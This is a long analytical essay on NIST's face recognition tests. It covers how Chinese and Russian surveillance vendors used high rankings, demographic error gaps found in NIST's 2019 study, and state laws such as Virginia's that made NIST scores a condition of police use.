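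Gerchick and Cagle, of the ACLU, point out that NIST can count an investigative search as a success if the right face appears anywhere on the candidate list, but police may ask for hundreds of candidates and pick the wrong one. They add that a good overall score can hide differences in error rates between demographic groups. One NEC algorithm found more than 98% of listed people in some of NIST's tests, yet in another test its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times the rate for white men. NIST published both results, but a buyer who looked only at the first would miss the disparity.

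The Federation of American Scientists doubts that having an officer review each match is enough, because the software is often better than people at matching faces and tends to fail on the hardest pictures, where an officer may be unable to correct it. An officer can, however, look for other evidence. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, but he was able to show that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated a match as only a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed and held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion.

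That ruling limits how police may use a match, and the judge did not need an error rate to make it. If other courts follow, it could help people such as the Tennessee woman who sued in September after nearly six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, treated a match as probable cause without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

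### Would buying without scores be worse?

Few police forces have the photographs, staff or computers to measure for themselves how much algorithms differ, so a force that ignored NIST's tests would have to rely on what vendors told it when choosing a product. Patrick Grother, who helps to lead the tests, told Wired that NIST tries "to bring sunlight and oxygen to the marketplace", and the tests plainly help buyers compare algorithms.

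The Policing Project accepts this argument even though it thinks NIST's tests are not enough. It wants legislators to make them a minimum requirement, so that police could buy only from vendors whose algorithms had tested as highly accurate for all relevant groups. A national or state body would then run scenario tests, which cost too much for most police forces, and each force would test its own system in use. Under this plan, a product could be rejected for a poor NIST score but not approved on a good one alone. This is close to what NIST means when it says that a listing is not an endorsement.

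The later tests are expensive, while the NIST score is free and available online. A city that adopted only the first part of the plan would usefully exclude some bad software, but it would also give its police an official-looking reason to buy any software that passed. Gerchick and Cagle oppose score requirements partly for this reason. They add that even perfectly accurate face recognition would be dangerous, because a government could use it to follow people from their homes to a protest or a doctor's office. A minimum score would not protect against this kind of tracking, since the products best suited to it would pass most easily.

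## Chinese and Russian surveillance companies in a US test

Some of the companies that would most easily have met a minimum score were supplying governments that had a record of repression. From 2017, Chinese and Russian developers led many of NIST's tables. They included the Chinese start-ups Yitu, SenseTime and Megvii, the Chinese security camera maker Hikvision, and NtechLab, the Russian company that won two awards in the 2017 Prize Challenge.

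Chinese and Russian companies entered on the same terms as everyone else. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) set no condition about nationality. As in 2000, entrants could quote their results if they added a notice that the government did not endorse the product.

### Leading the tables, 2017 to 2019

Yitu came first in four categories of the verification test in June 2017, a few months after the test opened. It accepted 95.5% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false pair in 10 million. Vocord, a Russian company, accepted 93.5%. Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test* called the test the "official guideline for U.S. government purchases".

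That description was wrong. Individual agencies could consult the scores, but nine years later the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory evaluation as something Congress might consider. In November 2018, Lee, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, used almost the same words to report another win for Yitu. Both writers probably took the phrase from publicity material. A buyer in another country who read either article could easily have thought that the US government recommended Yitu's software.

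By June 2018, Chinese and Russian organisations held the top five places in one verification ranking. Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* listed Yitu first, followed by a Chinese state research institute in Shenzhen, NtechLab, Vocord and Megvii. Yitu was expanding a research laboratory in Silicon Valley at the time.

In the November ranking, Yitu's algorithms came first and second, SenseTime's came third and fourth, the Shenzhen institute's came fifth and Megvii's came eighth. The South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech* later said that five Chinese companies took the top five places in 2018, but by Lee's account those places went to three organisations. The newspaper also reported that Chinese suppliers and state media had presented the rankings as proof of China's prowess.

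These were mostly results for verification, which matters less to police than identification. In the September 2019 identification test, Microsoft and NEC topped several categories, and Yitu and SenseTime were at or near the top in others, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. A company could still tell customers that it led the world without specifying the type of test or the category.

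Hikvision's best-known result came that same month, in a verification report dated 11 September 2019. It placed first on "wild" images, while Yitu placed first on three sets of visa photographs (Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results* lists all the winners). The wild images show uncooperative people and are the closest in that test to what a street camera records, so Hikvision's win was better evidence of surveillance capability than Yitu's three.

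### What the companies supplied to police

Less than four weeks later, the US Department of Commerce added 28 Chinese companies and government bodies to its Entity List, including Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department said they had been implicated in China's "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China. According to BuzzFeed News' *The US Just Blacklisted China’s Most Valuable Facial Recognition Startups*, the authorities there had detained more than a million people, and observers believed face recognition had helped them do it.

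SenseTime and Megvii denied working with state bodies in Xinjiang, although BuzzFeed News noted that researchers had found links between their software and the surveillance of minorities. The Chinese government denied mistreating anyone and described the camps as vocational training centres. The Commerce Department accused all 28 organisations together. This is strong evidence that the US government held the companies responsible, but the department did not specify what each one sold, to which police force, or when.

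IPVM, a trade publication that investigates the surveillance industry, found a Hikvision product page advertising that a camera could analyse a person's ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with at least 90% accuracy. Hikvision took the page down. It later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that a software update had removed the function, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*.

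NIST's test of Hikvision did not measure that function. Sorting a crowd by ethnicity is a different task from matching two pictures of one person, and police can do it without identifying anybody. Someone assessing the danger of Hikvision's cameras to Uyghurs would have learned from NIST's results that the company was good at recognizing uncooperative people, but not that it offered the feature aimed most directly at Uyghurs.

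NtechLab supplied software for Moscow's street cameras, and by January 2020 the city was running live face recognition on a large scale. The best-documented case of face recognition being used against a protester there is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and the court accepted that they had probably used face recognition. It found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but did not establish whose algorithm was used. The European Union also imposed sanctions on NtechLab in July 2023 over the use of its software in Moscow.

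### Did a ranking win any surveillance contracts?

No government is known to have cited a NIST ranking in a tender, contract or official statement as its reason for buying surveillance technology from any of these five companies. All the evidence that rankings helped the companies is indirect.

Yitu told Wired that customers in China and elsewhere asked about its test results. The trade publication Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, meaning that a supplier without one may not be considered. The South China Morning Post reported that policymakers referred to the results when buying, and that dozens of countries, including Singapore, Thailand, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and Ecuador, had bought Chinese face recognition products for uses such as police body cameras and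 city camera networks. The newspaper did not connect any of those purchases to a ranking.

A foreign interior ministry without its own laboratory might well have found a US government score reassuring. But a city buying a camera network also pays for cameras, storage, installation and perhaps a loan, so a supplier that offers the whole package cheaply could win the contract with a mediocre algorithm.

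Hikvision's first place on wild images came only weeks before the Commerce Department blacklisted it, so the ranking cannot explain the conduct the department condemned. In 2018, Congress had already barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision's products. Yitu first won more than two years before the blacklisting, and SenseTime and Megvii placed high in 2018, at least ten months before it. Those gaps are long enough for a ranking to have influenced some sales.

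The order of events fits better for NtechLab, since its prizes and its third place both came before Moscow's large-scale use of live face recognition. However, its chief executive said in 2017 that Russian police were already using its software on camera footage, so the prizes may have helped an existing relationship grow.

Police in Xinjiang or Moscow probably needed NIST's rankings least, because they could try the software on their own cameras and residents and had political reasons to buy from a domestic company. If the rankings helped these companies, it was more likely with foreign customers or investors. By October 2019 SenseTime was worth more than $7.5 billion and Megvii $4 billion, and US public pension funds and university endowments had helped to finance both, according to BuzzFeed News. Lee attributed such valuations to a boom in the market, and there is no way to tell how much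 ranking first in NIST's test added to them.

### The Entity List and a bill to close the test

American suppliers need a licence to export goods or technology to an organisation on the Entity List. For a face recognition company, the most serious threat was to its supply of chips, and BuzzFeed News named Nvidia and Qualcomm among the suppliers affected. The listing did not stop anyone from entering NIST's test. The export rule may not have applied, because entrants send software into the United States and receive only a score that NIST publishes for everyone.

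Still, it was odd for NIST to keep testing software from Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision free of charge and publishing how well it performed. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, and another part of the department had blacklisted the four companies for their alleged role in repression.

In May 2019, before the listing, the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sent NIST a draft bill called the End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act. It would have barred companies from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and other countries that consistently violated human rights from the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* noted that no North Korean or Iranian company appeared ever to have taken part, so in practice the draft was about China and Russia. It would also have required the secretaries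 of state and commerce to report within a year on how foreign governments used face recognition and other AI for authoritarian purposes.

The South China Morning Post obtained the draft through a freedom of information request, along with an email from Linda Acierto, deputy director of NIST's congressional affairs office. Acierto told colleagues that access to the test by "foreign bad actors" would be a "recurring concern", and that they had the "exact same conversation" at a Senate hearing in April. NIST knew about the objection at least five months before the Entity List decision, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether its scientists agreed with it. NIST declined to say whether it supported the bill.

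Sourabh Gupta, a researcher at the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, expected the proposal to become law in some form because the mood there was so hostile to China. But the test stayed open, and NIST's 2021 agreement, written more than a year after the Entity List decision, still did not bar any country.

### Blacklisted companies in the rankings after 2019

Dahua, a camera maker on the same list as Hikvision, ranked third in the verification table in August 2020, ten months after the listing. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* reported that SenseTime, NtechLab and Yitu were all in the top 30 of 146 entries. Seven of the top ten entries were Chinese.

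A place in the rankings does not prove that a company was still taking part, because an old entry can stay in a table for years, but some companies clearly were still taking part in 2023. NIST's February 2023 update included a new SenseTime algorithm, and SenseTime led two categories of the identification test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. CloudWalk, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List in 2020, led four other categories. Megvii submitted a new algorithm in the spring or early summer of 2023 and joined the leading group that July (Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*).

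Early in 2024 the Pentagon put Megvii and Yitu on its own list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Companies on that list cannot compete for Defense Department contracts, but they are not banned (Biometric Update, *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions*). Weeks later, Megvii tied for first place on visa photographs in NIST's verification test, failing to match only 3 in 10,000 genuine pairs (ID Tech, *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report*, 2024). The Pentagon took Megvii off its list in January 2025.

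Megvii and SenseTime were still among the most accurate verification developers in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing*. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed CloudWalk among the leaders but none of the five companies. The five may have stopped submitting algorithms, or newer algorithms may have overtaken theirs. NIST has not announced any exclusion that would explain their absence.

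In the questions and answers for *IREX 10*, its iris recognition test, NIST states that it cannot accept applications from "some countries or entities" because of US government prohibitions, but does not name them. In the same period, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) invited a "global audience" of developers to a free test on surveillance video, the kind of test most useful to a company that sells street cameras. The iris rule suggests that a similar rule for face recognition would have been workable.

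The US government was much stricter about Hikvision's sales. In June 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), prohibited the import and marketing of equipment that it had once authorised and later judged a security risk, though owners could keep using equipment they already had. In December Hikvision confirmed that it was leaving the US camera market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). Those measures protected American buyers from Hikvision's equipment but did little for people in Xinjiang, because the company's business there did not depend on American customers.

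### The FBI's list of certified scanners

A similar dispute broke out in 2025 over fingerprint scanners. The FBI keeps a public list of devices that meet its image-quality standards. It added Hikvision's HK300 scanner in January 2025 and recertified it in March.

On 15 July 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, asked the FBI's director to stop certifying such products. In their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), they counted 32 Chinese companies with certified devices and said that at least 14 of them had worrying ties to China's military or intelligence services. According to court records cited by the committee, one of the companies, Zhejiang Wellcom, bribed officials of China's police ministry in 2014 to get its fingerprint devices approved. The FBI certified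 one of Wellcom's scanners in 2025.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi argued that certification gave these companies the FBI's "seal of approval", which the companies could use to sell to customers in the United States and around the world. They acknowledged that federal agencies might be legally allowed to buy the HK300, because the 2018 ban might not cover a device that cannot redirect a user's data. They objected to Hikvision itself and never suggested that the scanner took poor fingerprints.

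The FBI's position resembles NIST's. Its list carries a notice that certification confirms only image quality and does not endorse one product over another. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers demand FBI reconsider certifying biometric scanners from China* reported that companies nevertheless marketed certified devices abroad as "U.S.-approved". The lawmakers asked for a written answer within 30 days. The FBI had not responded publicly when that article appeared, and it is not known to have replied publicly or removed the scanner since.

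The phrase "seal of approval" suits the FBI's list better than it suits NIST's tables. The FBI lists only devices that meet its standard, while NIST publishes companies' scores under their names, whether good or bad. For a company that does well, however, the NIST result is worth more than an FBI listing, because beating every American competitor is more impressive than meeting a minimum standard. The lawmakers' letter did not mention NIST's face tests, although Hikvision had come first in one of them and the same argument would apply.

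### The case for open entry, and the case against

Gupta thought that cutting Chinese researchers off from the test would feel satisfying at first but could do significant long-term damage, partly through lost information. That loss is the best argument for keeping the test open. Without Chinese and Russian entrants, American companies would have ranked higher in 2018 even though they had not improved, and readers would have underestimated what face recognition could do. Journalists and human rights groups would have lost independent figures on software that police were using to watch people. The public could not have bought the products and tested them, though intelligence agencies could perhaps have done so secretly.

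Anyone who wanted to restrain these companies had access to that information, but there is little sign that it helped. The Commerce Department justified its listing by citing repression in Xinjiang, which did not require an accuracy score. The trade press reported Hikvision's result on wild images as a win, though it could have served as a warning that a company already under suspicion was unusually good at recognising people without their consent.

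The companies received free measurements, some technical feedback and a good deal of publicity. The largest Chinese developers had plenty of their own face images to test on but, like any company, could not produce a trusted independent score by themselves, so the publicity was probably worth more to them than the measurements.

NIST could have published the results while trying to reduce the prestige they gave companies. Its agreement already sets conditions on how companies may quote their results, and NIST could have barred blacklisted companies from advertising theirs. But a ban would be hard to enforce in Zimbabwe or Ecuador, and state media could still have reported the published table. Hiding the companies' names would have stopped the boasting, but it would also have kept everyone else from learning which police suppliers had the best software.

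Refusing new entries from companies on the Entity List would have been a narrower step than Schatz's ban on whole countries. Most Chinese and Russian developers could have stayed in the test, and the Commerce Department would have stopped accepting software from companies it had itself blacklisted. Some information would have been lost, but not much, because the other entrants would still have shown roughly what the best software could do. Since hardly anyone used the blacklisted companies' scores to restrain surveillance, refusing their entries after October 2019 seems easier to justify than accepting them, although nobody has shown that a ranking won them a contract.

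Neither proposal would have limited face recognition itself. James Andrew Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that American politicians agreed about blocking Chinese technology but not about how to regulate the use of face recognition. By 2024, companies from Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were at or near the top of NIST's verification tables, and a police force that could no longer buy from Megvii could look to them for software of similar quality.

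## The 2019 demographic study and laws that made scores a condition of police use

In December 2019, three months after Hikvision placed first on wild images, NIST published results that many people did treat as a warning. Most of the algorithms it tested made more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others, and some of the gaps were very large. Of all American tests, this one is probably the most likely to have led officials to restrict face recognition.

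### Gender Shades

Much of the public argument about bias began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, rather than programs that recognize faces. *Gender Shades* first examined the photographs researchers used for testing. By a skin-type scale that dermatologists use, 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, the first Janus benchmark, and 86.2% of those in Adience, another benchmark, had lighter skin. A program could therefore do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good average score.

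Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection of face photos and tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on it. The programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but of no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

These programs guessed a person's sex from one picture, whereas face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still match her to her passport photo. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely cited *Gender Shades* and a follow-up study as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. But they also called the two studies a cautionary tale, and set out to measure whether face recognition had a similar problem.

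NIST had other reasons to study demographic differences in accuracy. A Georgetown University report had described how biased software could affect policing, and NIST had published error rates by sex, age and race for verification algorithms about once a month since 2017. Those figures already showed large gaps in false positives between groups, but they seem to have attracted little attention outside the industry until bias became a public controversy.

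### What NIST measured

In the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran the 189 algorithms on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures were US mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other three collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

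They applied the same threshold to everyone, because that is how nearly all real systems work. For a group g and a threshold T, the false match rate is

$$\mathrm{FMR}_g(T)=\frac{\text{comparisons of different people in } g \text{ that score at or above } T}{\text{all comparisons of different people in } g}$$

A demographic differential in false matches is a difference in the false match rate between groups. Most academic studies had overlooked it because they reported results with every group's false match rate fixed at the same value, say 1 in 1,000, and then compared how often the system missed true matches. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which makes the false match rates equal by construction.

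The false positive rate also depends on which people a tester compares. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which false positives were about 100 times as common when the two people shared an age group, sex and race as when the testers paired people at random. Random pairs often differ as much as an old man and a young woman, whom almost any software can tell apart.

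False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. With the immigration portraits, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians. Most verification algorithms produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. False positive rates were also higher for children and old people.

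Misses varied much less, usually by a factor below three, and the groups missed most often depended on the set of pictures. In the mugshots, the software missed Black people least often and Asian and American Indian people more often. Grother and colleagues warned that this might have nothing to do with race, since some groups may have had longer gaps between photographs. In the border pictures, misses were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attributed the contrast to picture quality. Police take mugshots with lighting designed for both dark and light skin, while border cameras have to work quickly in poor conditions.

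Suppose a system with 1,000 faces on its watchlist wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 passers-by from one group who are not on the list. With a hundredfold gap, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 100 from another group if everyone on the watchlist belonged to that second group. This is close to a worst case, because real watchlists are mixed and many algorithms had smaller gaps. Still, an average over the whole crowd would hide most of the difference.

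The study did not explain the gaps. Grother and colleagues did not measure skin tone or retrain any algorithm. They also did not use pictures from the internet or surveillance video, so most of their results come from better pictures than the grainy footage behind several wrongful arrests.

### The exceptions, and why 1:N results differ

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Grother and colleagues thought this was probably because developers train on faces from their own country. If so, at least part of the gap came from developers' choices and was avoidable.

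More important for police, some identification algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. Their developers were IDEMIA, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks, and the NEC algorithm was on many measures the most accurate NIST had tested. Identification algorithms have an advantage here because they can use information from a whole database. For instance, if a face resembles many people in the database, the software can require a closer match before reporting anyone. The six developers' algorithms also produced false positives at about the same rate regardless of database size, as one would expect from this kind of adjustment.

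A verification algorithm compares only two faces and cannot make that adjustment. The factors of 10 and 100 therefore describe verification best, although Grother and colleagues found that the gaps usually also appeared in identification.

Investigative searches use no threshold, so every search for someone who is not in the database produces false candidates, whatever the person's race. Grother and colleagues called false positive gaps "immaterial" in such cases and said that the human reviewer's accuracy is what matters. That seems slightly too strong. If the software rates strangers from one group as more alike, the top candidate may look more convincing, and a reviewer who sees the scores may trust them. Still, the study's most quoted numbers do not directly measure the kind of search that American police mostly run.

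### How Congress and industry read the results

NIST's Charles Romine testified to Congress in February 2020, less than two months after the study came out. Official reports have continued to cite its findings, though not always accurately. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as saying that NIST found the technology "performs better on lighter-skinned men than it does on darker-skinned women". The 2019 study did not measure skin tone, and the wording fits *Gender Shades* much better. A legislator who relied on that quote would not learn that false matches were the main problem.

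The industry drew a more favorable conclusion. In January 2020, Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *The Critics Were Wrong*. According to the paper's subtitle, the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents sellers of security equipment, cited the paper the next month in its own interpretation of NIST's data.

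This reading was partly right. The six exceptions were evidence against the claim that all face recognition was biased, and accurate algorithms generally had smaller gaps because they made fewer errors overall. But the existence of a few good products did not improve the ones police already owned. A buyer would also have to check the particular algorithm, since another from the same company may behave differently. The ACLU gave the example of an NEC algorithm that performed less evenly across demographic groups.

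Grother had warned against both kinds of generalisation when the study came out. He said in NIST's announcement that "it is usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms" (reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, 2019).

### City bans and company withdrawals

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, seven months before NIST's study. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that summer. The study cannot have caused these bans, but *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's test of Amazon's software were already public.

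Boston's ban in June 2020 and Portland's in September came after the study, which may have contributed to them. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, told the city council that he was not interested in the technology until it was 100% accurate. A warning should produce that sort of reaction, but his statement also implies that he might want the technology once it improved. The bans also came after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in May and protests against police racism spread across the country. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit became public on the same day that Boston's council voted.

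The companies withdrew even sooner after Floyd's death. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law. None of the three gave NIST's study, by then almost six months old, as its reason.

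The companies' scores do not explain their decisions either. Microsoft had come first in NIST's 2018 identification test, and Amazon had never entered. Academic researchers had publicly tested all three companies' software for bias, Microsoft's and IBM's in *Gender Shades* and Amazon's in the follow-up. IBM had responded to *Gender Shades* by building a better gender classifier. *Gender Shades* was much smaller than NIST's study, but it embarrassed famous companies by name and may have contributed more to the withdrawals. The protests best explain why all three companies withdrew in the same week.

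Police could still buy face recognition after the withdrawals, because NEC, IDEMIA, Clearview and others kept selling it. The study probably strengthened arguments already under way, but it is hard to find an American ban or cancelled purchase that clearly resulted from its numbers.

### Have the gaps closed?

NIST might also have reduced the harm by persuading developers to fix their algorithms. Grother and colleagues admitted in 2019 that developers who entered the tests had a prime incentive to reduce misses overall. NIST tried to use the target effect for fairness. It had been giving developers error rates by group since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences, and it planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that pushed them towards equal false positive rates.

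The results so far are disappointing. In September 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the companies at the top of NIST's verification tables had changed but the differences between groups remained. Developers had had almost seven years since the 2019 study to reduce those differences, and could resubmit their software every four months. Some companies may have closed their own gaps, and verification is the harder case, but developers as a whole have evidently found it easier to raise their rank than to make their software work equally well for all groups.

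Other recent tests also found differences by skin tone. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 study for the Department of Homeland Security in which 99% of 158 systems gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned people. That figure doesn't show how many people a real system would have turned away, since many of the lower scores may still have been above the threshold for a match. In a 2025 study for the department, some systems that used older, non-proprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. Someone whose face the software can't detect may have trouble at an automatic gate, but is also harder to follow with a camera.

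### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The state police were exempt. A year later legislators replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses and made a NIST score a condition of use. The Security Industry Association welcomed the change in *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) as the first state law to require NIST's evaluation for police systems. Virginia has since returned to a ban on local police use.

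Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, opposed lifting the ban and cited Williams's arrest, according to Insurance Journal (2022). On the other side, Clearview AI had hired six lobbyists. The Virginia Mercury credited them with part of the rewrite, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*.

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant NIST dataset and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The bill's official summary described the requirement as 98% "across all demographic groups", which would have been much stricter. The law itself allowed an algorithm to score 98% overall and lower for some groups, as long as officials considered the difference minimal.

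Legislators did not define "minimal", and no accepted definition existed. Grother and colleagues had noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

State purchasing officials had to turn the law into a list of products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) says that each approved algorithm had reached 98% on either five of NIST's verification datasets or three of its identification datasets. The directive gives no figure for demographic variation. The list included algorithms from Clearview, IDEMIA and Corsight, and a notice stated that inclusion was not an endorsement.

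The identification scores on that list came from searches without a threshold, in which only the top-ranked face counted. "98 percent" meant that when someone was in the database, the right face came first at least 98 times in 100. When someone was not in the database, the software always returned a wrong face, but this did not affect the score. An algorithm could qualify this way without meeting any numerical limit on false positives, the errors that had differed most between groups in NIST's study.

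The verification scores did take false matches into account, because NIST measures misses in that test at a threshold that limits false matches. But the limit applies to the overall rate, which can hide a much higher rate for one group. Verification also differs from what a detective does with a picture of an unknown suspect. The Virginia State Police (2024) nevertheless cited NIST's verification test as quality assurance for their system, which they used to search mugshots. Their supplier also updated the algorithm automatically during maintenance, so the version in use could change after someone had checked its score.

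The 98% minimum excluded bad software, but it was not demanding. A product could qualify even if it failed to rank the right person first about seven times as often as the best algorithm of June 2018. The score measured how reliably the police could find a person, which is the capability that bears on their power.

### Did the score restrain anyone?

Few Virginia police departments used face recognition even after the state allowed it. In 2025 the state surveyed 199 departments about the previous two years. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that 151 of the 154 with usable answers had not used it. Their most common reasons were a lack of money, never having considered it, a lack of staff, and the kinds of crime they investigated. Some mentioned difficulty complying with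 the state's policy and reporting rules. The summary of these reasons does not mention any product that had failed the accuracy requirement.

The paperwork may therefore have restrained a few departments, but there is no sign that the score did. The score reassured departments that wanted the technology. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reports that one department had started using Clearview under the new rules by June 2025. The state had approved Clearview's algorithm based on NIST's tests, which do not cover the company's own gallery.

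The Virginia State Police (2025), by contrast, reported that they had stopped using their system in March 2024 and had not replaced it a year later.

The 2022 law expired on 1 July 2026, as the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council told police and prosecutors in its *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again bars campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. The expiry should also restore the matching rule for local police. Legislators wrote the expiry date into the law in 2022, so the ban's return was not a response to any test result.

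### Washington and the federal bills

In 2019 the Washington State Legislature considered but did not enact *SHB 1654*, which would have required government bodies to follow special procurement rules for face recognition. The rules would have stayed in force at least until independent tests of the five most common systems found "no statistically significant variation" in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity and other characteristics.

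That would have been a poor standard even for someone who cared only about errors, because statistical significance depends heavily on the size of the test. With millions of pictures, even a trivial difference would be significant, and the restriction might never end. Officials could also have met the condition by using only a few hundred pictures, since a serious difference might not be significant in a test that small.

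Washington State's 2020 law requires agencies to test face recognition "in operational conditions" before using it to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it doesn't set a score the software must reach (Revised Code of Washington's *Testing—When required* (2020)). Vendors must also let independent testers check their software for unfair performance differences between groups, including by age and disability (Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations*). If testers find any, the vendor has 90 days to mitigate them, according to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020).

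This comes much closer to measuring what happens in actual use. Its weakness is that someone has to arrange the independent test and decide what counts as unfair. The 2019 bill also included the idea of testing by group before NIST's study did.

Washington and Colorado require both testing and a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous surveillance and real-time identification, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most other state restrictions do not depend on tests. For example, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Virginia law bans local police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) noted that California, New Hampshire and Oregon had restricted face recognition in police body cameras.

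Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Facial Recognition Act in July 2025. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4695* (2025), would require annual accuracy and bias testing by NIST for police agencies that use the technology. It also has sections on logging searches, audits and notice. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as pending in the House Judiciary Committee.

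| Measure | What it required or would require | Tested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bill, 2019 (not passed) | No significant variation between groups before restrictions end | The five most common systems, in operational conditions |
| Washington law, 2020 | A test before use, and mitigation of unfair differences within 90 days | Operational conditions, with no set score |
| Virginia law, 2022 to 2026 | 98% true positives and "minimal" variation between groups | NIST's stored pictures, in some cases with no threshold |
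| Facial Recognition Act of 2025 (pending) | Annual accuracy and bias tests | Tests by NIST |

Two national bodies have asked for stronger requirements. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Commission on Civil Rights wants deployed systems tested to confirm that their error rates are low in real use. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, want NIST to set enforceable limits on errors, with stricter limits for riskier uses. Either proposal would fix much of what was wrong with Virginia's rule, but both address only the software's error rates.

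### What if the software were never wrong?

Many opponents of face recognition think that tests of error miss the main danger. They argue that if a legislature restricts the software because it misidentifies people, or misidentifies some groups more than others, the case for the restriction depends on the software's accuracy, which may change. Washington's 2019 bill made this dependence explicit, and Commissioner Gross's position in Boston also depended on accuracy.

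Misses on NIST's mugshot test had fallen steeply by 2018, and in 2019 six developers had identification algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives between demographic groups. The gaps in verification have lasted longer, but they are not inevitable.

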